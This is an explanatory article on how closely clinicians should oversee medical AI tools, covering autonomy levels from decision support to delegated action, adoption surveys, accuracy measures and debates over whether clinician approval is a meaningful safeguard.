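# Clinician oversight of medical AI: deferral, supervision and the limits of medical benchmarks

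## Medical AI systems and the forms of clinician oversight

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from scans, records or text and uses them to do part of the work of care, such as reading an image, estimating a risk, answering a question or preparing an order. Much of it already runs in ordinary hospitals and on patients' phones. By January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had cleared more than 1,200 AI-enabled tools, according to *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026), an account of the first yearly review by ARISE, a Stanford–Harvard research network. People in medicine disagree about how closely a doctor or nurse must check such a tool before its output affects a patient, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of tool.

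### Five kinds of system

An image classifier sorts pictures into categories, such as mammograms that look suspicious and those that don't. Handler describes a 2025 study by Eisemann and colleagues in which radiologists in Germany who could choose to consult a classifier found more breast cancers without raising more false alarms.

A risk score reduces many measurements to one number, the estimated chance of some event. Handler's example is a hospital model that used continuous readings from wearable sensors to predict which patients were getting worse, at best 8 to 24 hours before the standard hospital alerts. That gave staff time to act before a cardiac arrest or a transfer to intensive care.

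Most of the newer kinds run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text to produce text. OpenEvidence answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. Doctors often start using it without going through the hospital's IT department.

Chat systems for patients do something similar for people with no medical training. Epic, a large US maker of electronic health records, has built one called Ask Emmie into MyChart, the website and app where patients see their records. TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* (2026) describes it as one of many launches early that year, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Health and Microsoft's Copilot Health. Ask Emmie uses the patient's chart to answer questions, and an Epic director told TechTarget that this makes a big difference to accuracy and safety.

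Finally, agents carry out a chain of steps inside other software. Unlike a system that reads mammograms, which only reports findings, an agent can change things in the world. In February 2026 Epic released AI Charting, which listens during a visit, drafts the doctor's note and queues up orders that fit the conversation. Landi (2026) reported in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* that by October, Epic's agents could also look things up and perform tasks in other companies' applications.

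### How many people use them

American doctors have taken up AI quickly. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and early February 2026. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reports that 72% of those who answered the relevant question had brought at least one AI application into their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The AMA announced that over 80% use AI at work, but the detailed results give 81% for "any awareness or use", which includes the 9% who were unsure which AI applications their practice offered.

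Most of this use is for tasks other than diagnosis. In the same survey, 39% of doctors used AI to summarise research and standards of care, three times the 2024 share. AI was used by 28% to document visits or billing codes and by 19% to draft replies to patients' messages. Only 17% used it to assist diagnosis, up from 12%. These figures are self-reported and count a doctor who uses a tool once a month the same as one who uses it all day. TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion* cites Epic's own figure that more than 85% of its customers use its AI in some capacity. But those customers are mostly health systems, and the share of individual doctors using it could be much lower.

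*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that 32% of US adults had asked a chatbot about health in the past year. The poll surveyed 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March, according to SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026). In later KFF polling, 29% said they did so at least monthly, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* (2026). The West Health–Gallup Center had found a rate of one in four a few months earlier, in a poll of more than 5,500 adults, according to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026). The pollsters asked different questions, so the gap between 25% and 32% is poor evidence of growth. According to OpenAI's internal count, about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users ask something about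 health each week, which would be some 200 million people.

More than half of the people in the Gallup survey who used AI this way used it to supplement care, before or after seeing a doctor. Others had no doctor involved. Among recent users, 27% told Gallup they did not want to pay for a visit and 14% said they could not. KFF (2026) found that 18% of users gave the lack of a regular provider as a major reason for using AI. Even when patients have a doctor, the doctor may not know they use AI. In the AMA survey, 30% of physicians thought most of their patients were probably using AI, and 8% said most of their patients told them so. Any rule about clinicians approving AI output can govern only the tools that run inside a clinic or under a prescription, not these conversations.

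### The autonomy gradient

The usual terms for oversight describe the human's role when the AI acts. A clinician in the loop reviews and approves each output before it affects the patient. A clinician on the loop monitors the AI as it acts and can step in. When clinicians are out of the loop, the AI decides and acts with no human review. *AI Supports Better Decisions*, a one-page graphic from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), orders the three from most to least oversight.

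The term "in the loop" is too broad. It describes both a doctor who glances at a risk score while deciding for herself and one who clicks "sign" under forty orders that software wrote. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* calls the concept "widely endorsed but poorly defined".

Liu and Liu (2026) propose a finer scale in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November. Their clinical autonomy gradient has five levels, defined by who has the authority to carry out an action and whether a human must authorise it for the particular case.

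| Level | What the software does | Who authorises the action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Supplies information | The clinician decides and acts | OpenEvidence |
| A1, advisory decision support | Advises on a decision | The clinician decides and acts | Epic's Best Care Choices |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that is ready to run | A clinician, for each case, before release | Drafted replies in MyChart |
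| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits | Nobody for the single case; a clinician sets the limits beforehand | UpDoc insulin software |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adapts its scope | Nobody for the single case | None of these products |

The examples are inferences from public descriptions of the products, not Liu and Liu's own classification. They also simplify slightly, because Liu and Liu assign a level to a task and an action within a workflow, so one product can span several levels. OpenEvidence is at A0 when a doctor looks up a drug's side effects, but at or close to A1 when she types in her patient's details and asks what to prescribe.

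Best Care Choices searches 320 million de-identified patient records for people similar to the doctor's current patient. It shows the doctor which treatments those people received and which worked, but the doctor still has to write the prescription. According to TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026), sixty organisations had tried it early, and some found that the most common drug was not the best one for a certain type of patient.

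At level A2, the software writes drafts for people to review. BJC, a health system in St. Louis, and Washington University (WashU) use an Epic tool that reads a patient's incoming message, checks the relevant parts of the record and drafts an answer. WashU states that the AI never sends anything to a patient itself; a member of the care team reviews each draft first. Epic's queued orders are also A2 if a doctor must sign them.

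UpDoc is the clearest case of A3. It helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. A clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient logs glucose readings, meals and symptoms, by voice or text if they like, and the software applies the rule and issues the next instruction. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes no step at which a clinician approves the individual dose, though clinicians can monitor the data as it comes in. (The AI-supported prescribing that Utah began piloting around January 2026 raises the same issue.)

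The FDA cleared UpDoc after judging it equivalent to an earlier insulin product, d-Nav, and accepting its software documentation and tests of whether patients and clinicians could operate it safely. The agency's entry under "clinical studies" is "not applicable". Under the plan the FDA authorised for future updates, the dosing logic must stay deterministic, meaning that the same readings always produce the same dose. This makes UpDoc much more predictable than an LLM choosing doses, but it is not evidence that patients do better. The clearance dates from 23 December 2025, and in June 2026 the company named Cleveland Clinic among its first sites, according to Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy.

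A system at A4 would go further and, for example, decide on its own over several months that insulin alone was failing and start a second drug.

### Why the step from A2 to A3 matters most

Liu and Liu mark two boundaries on their scale. The first is between A1 and A2, where the software begins to prepare actions that can be carried out without changes. The second, which they call the delegation boundary, is between A2 and A3, where the software begins to carry out those actions without anyone authorising each case at the time.

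Moving from A2 to A3 reverses what happens when the clinician does nothing. At A2 a draft waits for the clinician, whereas at A3 an instruction goes out unless someone stops it, so an error can reach the patient before anyone has reviewed it. Because the clinician at A3 has approved a rule rather than each dose, a mistake in the rule repeats with every reading until someone notices the pattern. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a chapter of an online handbook for academic medical centres, describes the failures of such systems as faster, harder to trace and more likely to cascade than those that follow when a clinician misreads a recommendation. The chapter also mentions that some inbox tools, in some configurations, send replies to patients automatically. The same kind of software that WashU runs at A2 can therefore operate at A3 elsewhere, perhaps only because a setting is different.

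Moving from A2 to A3 also changes what evidence is needed. The error rate that matters at A2 is that of the software and the clinician together, but at A3 patients are exposed to the software's own error rate, at least until monitoring detects the problem. It also becomes harder to determine who is responsible for the harm.

Not every A3 action is dangerous. Epic has a tool that reads chest X-ray reports and can schedule the follow-up appointments radiologists recommend. Staff can cancel a mistaken appointment but not an insulin overdose. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, proposes limiting agents according to how reversible and consequential their actions are, with human oversight before high-consequence actions instead of a nominal check at the end. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* uses a similar scale, with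 levels that also follow delegated authority. It treats clinical risk as partly separate because a little autonomy in an invasive procedure can be riskier than a lot in a harmless one.

Liu and Liu require the authorisation at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. If a clinician signs without reading, the system is nominally at A2 but operates somewhere near A3. They proposed the scale in a viewpoint article, and they say independent researchers still need to test whether different people would assign the same system to the same level. They don't treat the top of the scale as a goal, since A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task.

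### Sensitivity, specificity, predictive value and calibration

Whether to let software act alone depends partly on how often it is wrong, and whether it misses disease or flags healthy people. One invented example can illustrate four common measures of this. In a group of 1,000 patients, 50 have a disease, and a program flags those it classifies as ill.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
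|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the program flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, also 90%. A doctor looking at a flagged patient wants to know how likely that patient is to be ill. This is the positive predictive value, here 45 of 140, or 32%. About two in three flags are false alarms despite the high sensitivity and specificity, because healthy people outnumber ill ones by 19 to 1. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who are healthy, here 855 of 860, or 99.4%.

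Predictive values depend on how common the disease is among the patients. In a specialist clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the same program flags 180 of them along with 80 healthy people, so its positive predictive value rises to 69%. Accuracy can also be badly misleading. The program in the table classifies 900 of 1,000 patients correctly, while a program that never flagged anyone would classify 950 correctly.

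When the program also gives probabilities, calibration is how closely they match what actually happens. Suppose the program gives 40 of its 140 flagged patients an 80% chance of disease and the other 100 a 13% chance. If 32 of the 40 and 13 of the 100 turn out to be ill, the program is well calibrated on these patients, and a clinician knows whom to see first. If it gave all 140 an 80% chance, it would be badly overconfident, since only 32% are ill. Calibration alone is not enough, because a program that gave each of the 1,000 patients a 5% chance, the overall rate of disease, would be perfectly calibrated but would not help a clinician tell which patients are ill.

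Approval can catch only some of the errors in the table. A clinician who checks every flag can rule out the 95 false alarms, but she will not find the 5 ill people the program missed unless she also looks at the 860 unflagged patients.

### Five views on approval

One view is that a clinician should approve everything. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, leans that way in The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption* (2026), where he insists that AI should enhance physicians and not replace them. AMIA worries that approval is a weak safeguard, because the clinician at the point of care often has too little information, and too little understanding of the system, to check its output properly. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) proposes that AI act alone on cases that meet set criteria and support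 clinicians on the rest. A *JAMA* viewpoint, quoted in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, would have AI act alone where it is better, which its writers expect to be the case for most of the thinking work in medicine. The AMA's October 2026 framework for AI agents, summarised in Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, would widen autonomy in steps, with a system earning clinical authority through evidence and keeping it only while it performs.

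## The case for a clinician approving every decision

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, is the best-known defender of physician control over medical AI. Its policy-making assembly, the House of Delegates, considered AI at both of its 2026 meetings.

### What the AMA asks for

In June, delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA) told its leaders to seek laws requiring AI tools to work "at the direction of the treating physician", according to Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026). Developers would also have to supply evidence, open to outside audit, that the tools are safe and effective. The AMA summed up its June policies by calling AI an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker.

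In November the AMA added that no AI system can hold a licence as a physician. This conflicts with the licensing scheme for AI that researchers Bressman and Bergman set out in Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*. In their example, a model at a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors could earn a licence for a limited set of tasks by passing medical exams and then working under supervision.

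Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that "physicians have to be in the loop". He doubted that anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room. The American College of Physicians took a similar position in 2024, saying that AI should enhance human intelligence and not replace it, according to Medical Xpress' *New policy recommends AI tech should augment physician decision-making, not replace it* (2024).

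None of this quite requires a clinician to approve every decision. A doctor who sets the maximum dose and the adjustment rule in UpDoc's insulin software is arguably directing it, though she never sees the individual doses. A rule about who can hold a licence doesn't specify how often the licence holder must look at the software's work. The AMA's October framework for AI agents lets oversight change as evidence accumulates. The association came closer to requiring this in November 2025, when it told lawmakers that physicians should actively review and validate AI outputs, according to *AMA says doctors should be at the forefront of AI* (Lagasse, 2025). It is firmest about insurance. It opposes letting autonomous or even semiautonomous AI replace a physician's review in insurers' decisions about whether to cover treatment, according to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*.

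So the strict view goes somewhat further than the AMA does, but it draws on the same arguments.

### What the clinician knows and the software doesn't

Whyte says in a statement quoted by TechTarget that patients deserve a physician who "understands their individual needs". A doctor can press on a sore abdomen or notice that a patient is out of breath after crossing the room. She may also remember that the patient stopped taking last year's tablets because he couldn't afford them. Much of this never gets into the record that the software reads.

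Suppose a program drafts an order for a blood thinner that is standard for the patient's condition and fits his chart. But his doctor knows he takes a lot of ibuprofen from the supermarket, which makes bleeding more likely, so she changes the plan.

This argument works only if the clinician has relevant information the software lacks and thinks of it when she signs. A doctor who approves drafts from another city, for patients she has never met, has roughly the same information as the software. How much more a clinician knows also depends on the task. Most of the information needed to read a mammogram is in the image, and a chat system that interviews the patient could include a question about ibuprofen.

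Having a clinician approve every case makes sense when nobody can tell beforehand which patients' records are missing something important, because the software can't flag a fact it has no trace of. But if a decision plainly depends on a physical examination, a nurse or doctor could do the examination first and enter the result. The argument therefore supports approval by someone who has met the patient, for decisions that depend on examination or history. It gives much less support to approval by whichever clinician is available.

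### Patients unlike the training data

A model may do badly on people who differ from the patients it was trained on, and its answers for them can look just as confident as its answers for anyone else. The AMA's October framework covers this under "population fit", which clinicians should assess before they rely on a system, according to Kallur. The association has also told a Senate committee that developers must train models on unbiased data, according to *AMA outlines 4 AI policy priorities* in Becker's Hospital Review.

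Some mismatches between a model's training data and its patients are easy to foresee. If a model was trained only on data from adults, a hospital can block its use on children, and no doctor needs to approve each adult case for that reason. Unexpected mismatches are harder to handle. For example, a patient may have a rare inherited disorder that changes what an ordinary blood result means. If the software doesn't flag that case as difficult, a rule that sends only difficult cases to a doctor will miss it.

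This is probably the best argument for checking every decision, since any patient could be the one who needs the check. It still requires the doctor to notice that something is wrong and to do better than the software on unusual patients, and neither is certain. A disorder that was rare in the training data is probably rare in the doctor's experience too, and how often clinicians catch AI errors has to be measured by experiment. If software could reliably recognise unfamiliar patients, the argument would support referring only those patients to a doctor.

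### Someone who answers for the decision

A patient who has been harmed may want to ask the person who chose the treatment why they chose it. If that person is a doctor, the patient can ask them directly, complain to a medical board or sue. Software can produce an explanation, but it has no medical licence that a board could revoke.

*Beyond the Exam*, an essay on governing autonomous clinical AI, treats this as the main issue. It argues that tests of medical skill can't settle whether to deploy a system, because they measure whether it performs like a physician, not whether anyone can hold it accountable like one. It proposes "ethical redlines", kinds of clinical decision that would stay under human authority. This is a bolder claim than the AMA's, because the redlines would apply however well the AI performed.

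The need for accountability doesn't by itself mean that a clinician must approve every decision, because people in medicine already answer for decisions they haven't personally approved. The director of a hospital laboratory answers for thousands of automated blood counts that she never sees. A named doctor could answer for an insulin program in much the same way, if she could explain it to patients, change its limits and switch it off. Many people would want a human being to decide each time in a few grave matters, and withdrawing life support is an obvious candidate. For other decisions, accountability requires a person who can be reached and has real power over the system, but it allows the software to act alone on individual cases.

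Kallur reports that the AMA's October framework assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. A doctor who signs a draft she has no practical way to check falls short on most of these criteria, so her signature adds little accountability.

### What the patient wants

Treatment choices often depend on a patient's priorities as well as the likely outcomes. According to TechTarget, a framework that the AMA wrote with the Digital Medicine Society keeps physicians responsible for decisions that reflect patients' goals, circumstances and preferences.

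Suppose there are two treatments for a throat cancer. Surgery cures 80% of patients but leaves most of them hoarse for life, while radiation cures 70% and usually spares the voice. A teacher might reasonably choose radiation, and a retired accountant might choose surgery. A program that recommended surgery to both because of its higher cure rate would serve the teacher badly, even though its probabilities were exactly right.

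But these preferences belong to the patient. A doctor's approval protects them only if she knows what they are, and she is no better placed than software if neither has asked. The argument most firmly establishes that the patient should make an informed choice. A clinician may well be the best person to help, particularly when the patient is frightened or doesn't yet know what he wants. That is a good reason for a conversation before a major treatment, but it has little bearing on a task like measuring a tumour, where there is no treatment to choose.

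Case-by-case approval also misses some value judgements because they are made before a clinician reviews any case. Whoever sets the threshold at which a program flags a mammogram decides how many false alarms to accept for each extra cancer found. A radiologist who reviews the flags one at a time can dismiss a false alarm but cannot change the threshold.

### One mistake repeated across many patients

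Surveys suggest that roughly half of US physicians use OpenEvidence, according to KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026). If OpenEvidence gave a wrong answer about a common drug, the same mistake could reach patients across the country. Doctors working without it also make mistakes, but those mistakes tend to vary from doctor to doctor.

This matters even when the average error rate stays the same. Suppose 1,000 doctors each treat 20 patients with some condition, 20,000 in all. If each treatment independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 1,000 patients will get the wrong one, and the total will rarely fall outside about 940 to 1,060. Now suppose every doctor follows one program, which has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that makes the treatment wrong for all of these patients. The expected number of wrong treatments is still 1,000, but there is now a 95% chance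 of none and a 5% chance of 20,000. A health system that could cope with 1,000 errors spread over many clinics might not cope with 20,000 at once.

Clinicians can guard against this only if their judgement is independent of the software. A doctor who checks an AI-drafted order against a tool built on the same model, or on the same flawed study, may find the same mistake there. She also sees too few patients to spot a pattern. If a flaw doubled the error rate from 5% to 10%, she would see about two wrong treatments in 20 instead of one, and could easily attribute the difference to chance. An analyst with everyone's records would see errors rise from 1,000 to 2,000.

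For this reason the argument supports central monitoring more than individual approval. The AMA's June policy also calls for audits of AI-driven review tools, every year and after significant changes to the model, its training data or clinical guidelines, TechTarget reports. A single correction to shared software reaches every user, while 1,000 doctors with a bad habit must each unlearn it. KFF's figure shows how widely an error could spread but isn't evidence that one has.

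### Ranji's argument from quality improvement

Sumant Ranji, a physician, argues instead from the long effort to measure and improve the quality of hospital care. His *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians* responds to the *JAMA* viewpoint that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI.

That effort relied on Avedis Donabedian's division of quality into structure, process and outcome. Structure covers the setting, such as staff and equipment. Process is what clinicians do, including the tests they order and the diagnoses they make. Outcome is what happens to the patient. Reformers looked for processes that were associated with good outcomes, measured them and tried to improve them. Some processes were strongly linked to outcomes, but health systems widely adopted other measures on weak evidence. The measures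 also tended to miss trust, communication and unintended harm.

Ranji thinks researchers studying AI risk making the same mistake. Many of the studies in which AI beats doctors measure processes, such as gathering information, choosing tests, making a diagnosis or following a guideline, and much of this work uses simulated patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an LLM gave clinicians decision support. Documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans improved, but the rate of treatment failure, the main clinical outcome, did not.

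A better diagnosis won't help a patient who would have received the same drug anyway, or who can't get the drug at all. But the argument depends on how weak the link is between better performance on a given task and better outcomes for patients, and Ranji accepts that this link is sometimes strong. Finding a treatable cancer earlier is more likely to help someone than writing a fuller note.

The Kenyan trial also tested software that advised clinicians, so it provides little direct evidence about AI acting alone. If anything, its result is disappointing for the arrangement that the AMA prefers. Clinician approval is itself a process, and a hospital could record that doctors had signed every AI draft and still not know whether any patient was better off. By Ranji's standard, someone would also have to test whether approval improves patients' outcomes.

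He wants real-world comparisons of outcomes, patients' experience and safety before AI replaces clinicians, whether they work alone or with AI. That is a more modest position than requiring a clinician to approve every decision. It is a reason to keep clinicians in their present roles while researchers run the trials, and it would no longer apply if AI alone did better in those trials.

### The profession's stake

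Doctors have a stake in whether clinicians must approve every decision, because their pay and standing depend partly on decisions that only they can make. That doesn't make the arguments for approval wrong, but it is a reason to look at what else the profession asks for. The AMA reports that 85% of physicians in its 2026 survey wanted to be consulted or directly involved when their workplace adopts AI, and that physicians ranked clear liability rules first among the regulatory steps that would build their trust in it.

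On 9 November, AMA delegates voted to seek laws protecting physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or who reject its advice. The same policy would make the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable when a defective product harms a patient, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. This is in slight tension with the argument from accountability. If a doctor's approval is valuable because she answers for the result, each exemption makes it less valuable. But a doctor who fears a lawsuit whenever she overrules the software isn't free to overrule it, and then her approval means very little. The AMA's liability framework also leaves physicians with part of the responsibility, which they share with developers and health systems, as Bruce (2026) reported in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

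The AMA's billing proposals suggest that it isn't simply protecting doctors' work from machines. The association runs the coding system that American insurers use to recognise and pay for medical services. It has proposed codes that would let hospitals bill for software that interprets scans, laboratory panels or heart-rhythm recordings without a physician doing the analysis, according to National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition*. Nursing organisations object that hospitals could then bill for an algorithm's work while bedside nurses still couldn't bill for their own.

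Whyte told Axios that he doesn't think performing a diagnostic test is, by itself, the practice of medicine, which would reconcile these codes with the AMA's stance on oversight. On that view, software could read a heart tracing alone while a doctor remained in charge of the patient, but the doctor would be approving a treatment based on a reading that no clinician had checked.

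## The case that clinician approval is a weak safeguard

A doctor's approval protects patients only if she can find the software's mistakes and act on them. Some doctors and lawyers think she often can't. In their view, requiring her approval mostly makes her responsible for errors that developers and hospitals are better able to prevent. They want stronger safeguards that don't depend on a busy person noticing an error in time.

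The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, an article in *The BMJ*. They argue that this moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. American regulators have put part of that in writing. The Federation of State Medical Boards wrote in 2024 that the physician "should be held accountable for any harms that occur", in a passage quoted by Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*

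### The thyroid nodule

Toro-Tobon and colleagues begin with a routine appointment in which a hormone specialist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and finds a nodule, or lump, that she judges to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer.

If the doctor accepts the software's flag, the patient may have an unnecessary needle biopsy and perhaps further unnecessary treatment. If she overrides it, she has to document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the software was right, the patient's cancer treatment will start late and the doctor could be liable for the delay.

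A hypothetical example shows why accepting the software's flag is the safer choice for the doctor. Suppose the software flags cancer in 100 patients for whom she sees a cyst, and 5 of them have cancer. That rate would not be unusually low. *Evaluation and Management of Thyroid Nodules* (Moorthy, 2026) reports that fewer than 10% of all thyroid nodules are malignant. Most of those are tiny, slow-growing cancers that rarely affect survival, so perhaps one of the five patients would be much worse off for a late diagnosis. Accepting every flag would find the 5 cancers that overriding them all would miss, but it would also put 95 people through a needless biopsy.

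Which policy is better for patients depends on how bad a biopsy is compared with a late diagnosis, and people could reasonably disagree about that. But the doctor has a personal reason to accept the flag even when she is fairly sure it's wrong. A biopsy that finds nothing usually ends with a relieved patient and no complaint, while each missed cancer leaves a record showing that she dismissed a warning.

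The pressure to agree is weaker when the software rates a finding as harmless. A doctor who thinks a nodule looks dangerous can order a biopsy against the software's advice at little legal risk, though agreeing would still be quicker. The legal incentives favour the more cautious option, so they push her towards agreeing with the AI mainly when it flags a problem. The example also can't show how often doctors give in. For that we need the experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong.

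### Supervisors who may not exist

In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2025), a law professor at the University of Michigan, describes three layers of oversight. Regulators review some products centrally, hospitals test them locally, and individual clinicians deal with whatever is left. He thinks that clinicians are left with a large share of the oversight and that most are poorly prepared for it.

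*Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that did well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others. It had learned features of the first hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. A doctor at a second hospital, looking at a single X-ray and the algorithm's answer, would have little chance of working this out.

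Under the FDA's October 2022 guidance, decision-support software could stay outside the agency's device rules if it merely informed a clinician. To qualify, it had to avoid urgent decisions, offer more than one recommendation and explain the basis for them, because people who are in a hurry or given a single answer tend to go along with the machine. These precautions are sensible, but as Price (2024) points out in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4*, they still rely on a capable supervisor, a clinician with the time, training and inclination to study the recommendations instead of picking the first on the list.

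Some places have no suitable clinician. Price told the University of Michigan Law School that if a tool can do an ophthalmologist's work but needs an ophthalmologist to check its answers, "you just lost the value of the tool". AI might help most where specialists are scarce, and requiring a specialist to approve everything would keep it out of those places.

He therefore proposes different remedies for the short and long run. As long as clinicians remain in the loop, he wants hospitals to define their role. Checking a result for accuracy is a different job from explaining it kindly to a frightened patient, and a doctor who is good at one may have no time for the other. In the long run, he wants developers to build and test AI that works safely with little clinician oversight, which would mean stronger checks on the software and a looser requirement for clinician supervision.

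### Harms that show only across groups

Even an expert with plenty of time sees patients individually, and some harms are visible only across many patients. *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) excerpts a June 2026 viewpoint in *The Lancet* in which Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues make this argument. They say clinician review is more symbolic than protective, partly because a single reviewer, whom policy treats as neutral, can't detect harms to people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group.

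An invented example shows how such a harm can hide. Suppose that 1,000 people have a disease and a program misses 120 of them.

| Missed by the program | White patients | Black patients | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40 of 400 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 60 of 500 (12%) |
| Men | 56 of 400 (14%) | 4 of 100 (4%) | 60 of 500 (12%) |
| All | 96 of 800 (12%) | 24 of 200 (12%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |

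The program misses 12% of women and 12% of men, and 12% of both white and Black patients. But it misses Black women twice as often as white women, which shows up only when the results are broken down by race and sex together. A doctor who treats five of these Black women should expect the program to miss one. She may never find out, because when the program misses a patient, it gives her nothing to approve or reject.

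*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) discusses a similar case in real software, a risk algorithm based on costs that disadvantaged Black patients. If health systems have spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, cost understates Black patients' need. A doctor reading one patient's low score would probably see nothing odd about it.

This argument is stronger than one about busy or badly trained doctors, because more time and training wouldn't solve the problem. But it applies only to harms that form a pattern across patients. If software drafts a dangerous dose for one patient, the doctor may be the only person who could notice.

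### Four conditions, applied to one visit

In *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen proposed a test for whether a clinician's oversight is real. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, the clinician needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene.

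In a hypothetical fifteen-minute visit, a family doctor sees a 62-year-old woman with swollen ankles. Software listens to the conversation, drafts the note and queues three orders, including one for a diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed water. But the patient takes amlodipine, a common blood-pressure drug that can itself cause swollen ankles. Lowering her amlodipine dose or switching her to another drug would probably be better, because a diuretic may not help and could make her dizzy.

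The doctor surely knows about amlodipine, but she may not know whether the software checks its orders against the patient's drug list. If she wrongly believes that it does, she has less reason to think about side effects herself. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that doctors can't inspect the training data or control the updates. Even if she learned last year how the software behaves, that may have changed.

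Time is the easiest condition to quantify. If a clinician sees 20 patients a day, each with three queued orders, and needs a minute to check each order properly, the checking takes an hour a day. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (Yu, 2026) describes the condition as "cognitive space", which suggests that she also needs to be free of interruptions for that hour.

She has the formal authority to reject the diuretic, but her clinic could weaken that authority, for example by requiring a written reason whenever she rejects an order but not when she accepts one. She would then face a smaller version of the thyroid specialist's problem.

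Here, the practical ability to intervene may involve more than deleting the order with a click. Suppose the drafted note also gives heart failure as the cause of the swelling. If the clinician deletes the order but overlooks the note, the next doctor may treat the patient for a disease the patient doesn't have.

A correction can also fail after the reviewer has made it. In London in 2025, an AI tool called Annie summarised a hospital visit for a man with severe tonsillitis. The summary wrongly listed angina and type 2 diabetes, and named a hospital that doesn't exist. A medical summariser at his practice spotted problems, but was distracted and saved the original draft instead of the corrected one. The man was then invited to a diabetic eye screening, and a nurse found the false entry the next day. A representative of Britain's National Health Service called it "a one-off case of human error",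 according to the newsletter *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It’s Wrong?* Saving the wrong draft was a human error, but the software had invented the diagnoses.

The four conditions are useful because a hospital can check each one before it counts a signature as a safeguard. But they come from a commentary, which doesn't show how many more errors clinicians would catch if they met all four.

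### Putting the safeguards elsewhere

One alternative is to test the clinician and the software together before release. Peter McCulloch, an Oxford professor of surgery, and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* that nobody can assume clinicians' decisions will match an algorithm's recommendations. HealthExec reports that they want algorithms tested for safety both on a computer and when they influence people's decisions.

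A hospital could first log the tool's outputs without showing them to anyone and compare them with what happened to the patients. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls this silent deployment. This step measures the software alone. The hospital could then show the outputs to clinicians and record which ones they accept, edit or reject.

Suppose the software alone finds 90 of 100 cancers and the doctors alone find 85. Together they might find 95, if the doctors keep the software's correct flags and add cancers it missed, or only 84, if they dismiss some correct flags and stop looking carefully at unflagged scans. A hospital can't predict which will happen from the separate scores. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) presents a procedure for measuring such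 effects as a basis for deployment. The results of such a test apply only to clinicians like those tested, which is one reason Price also wants the FDA to have developers test how their systems perform with minimal oversight.

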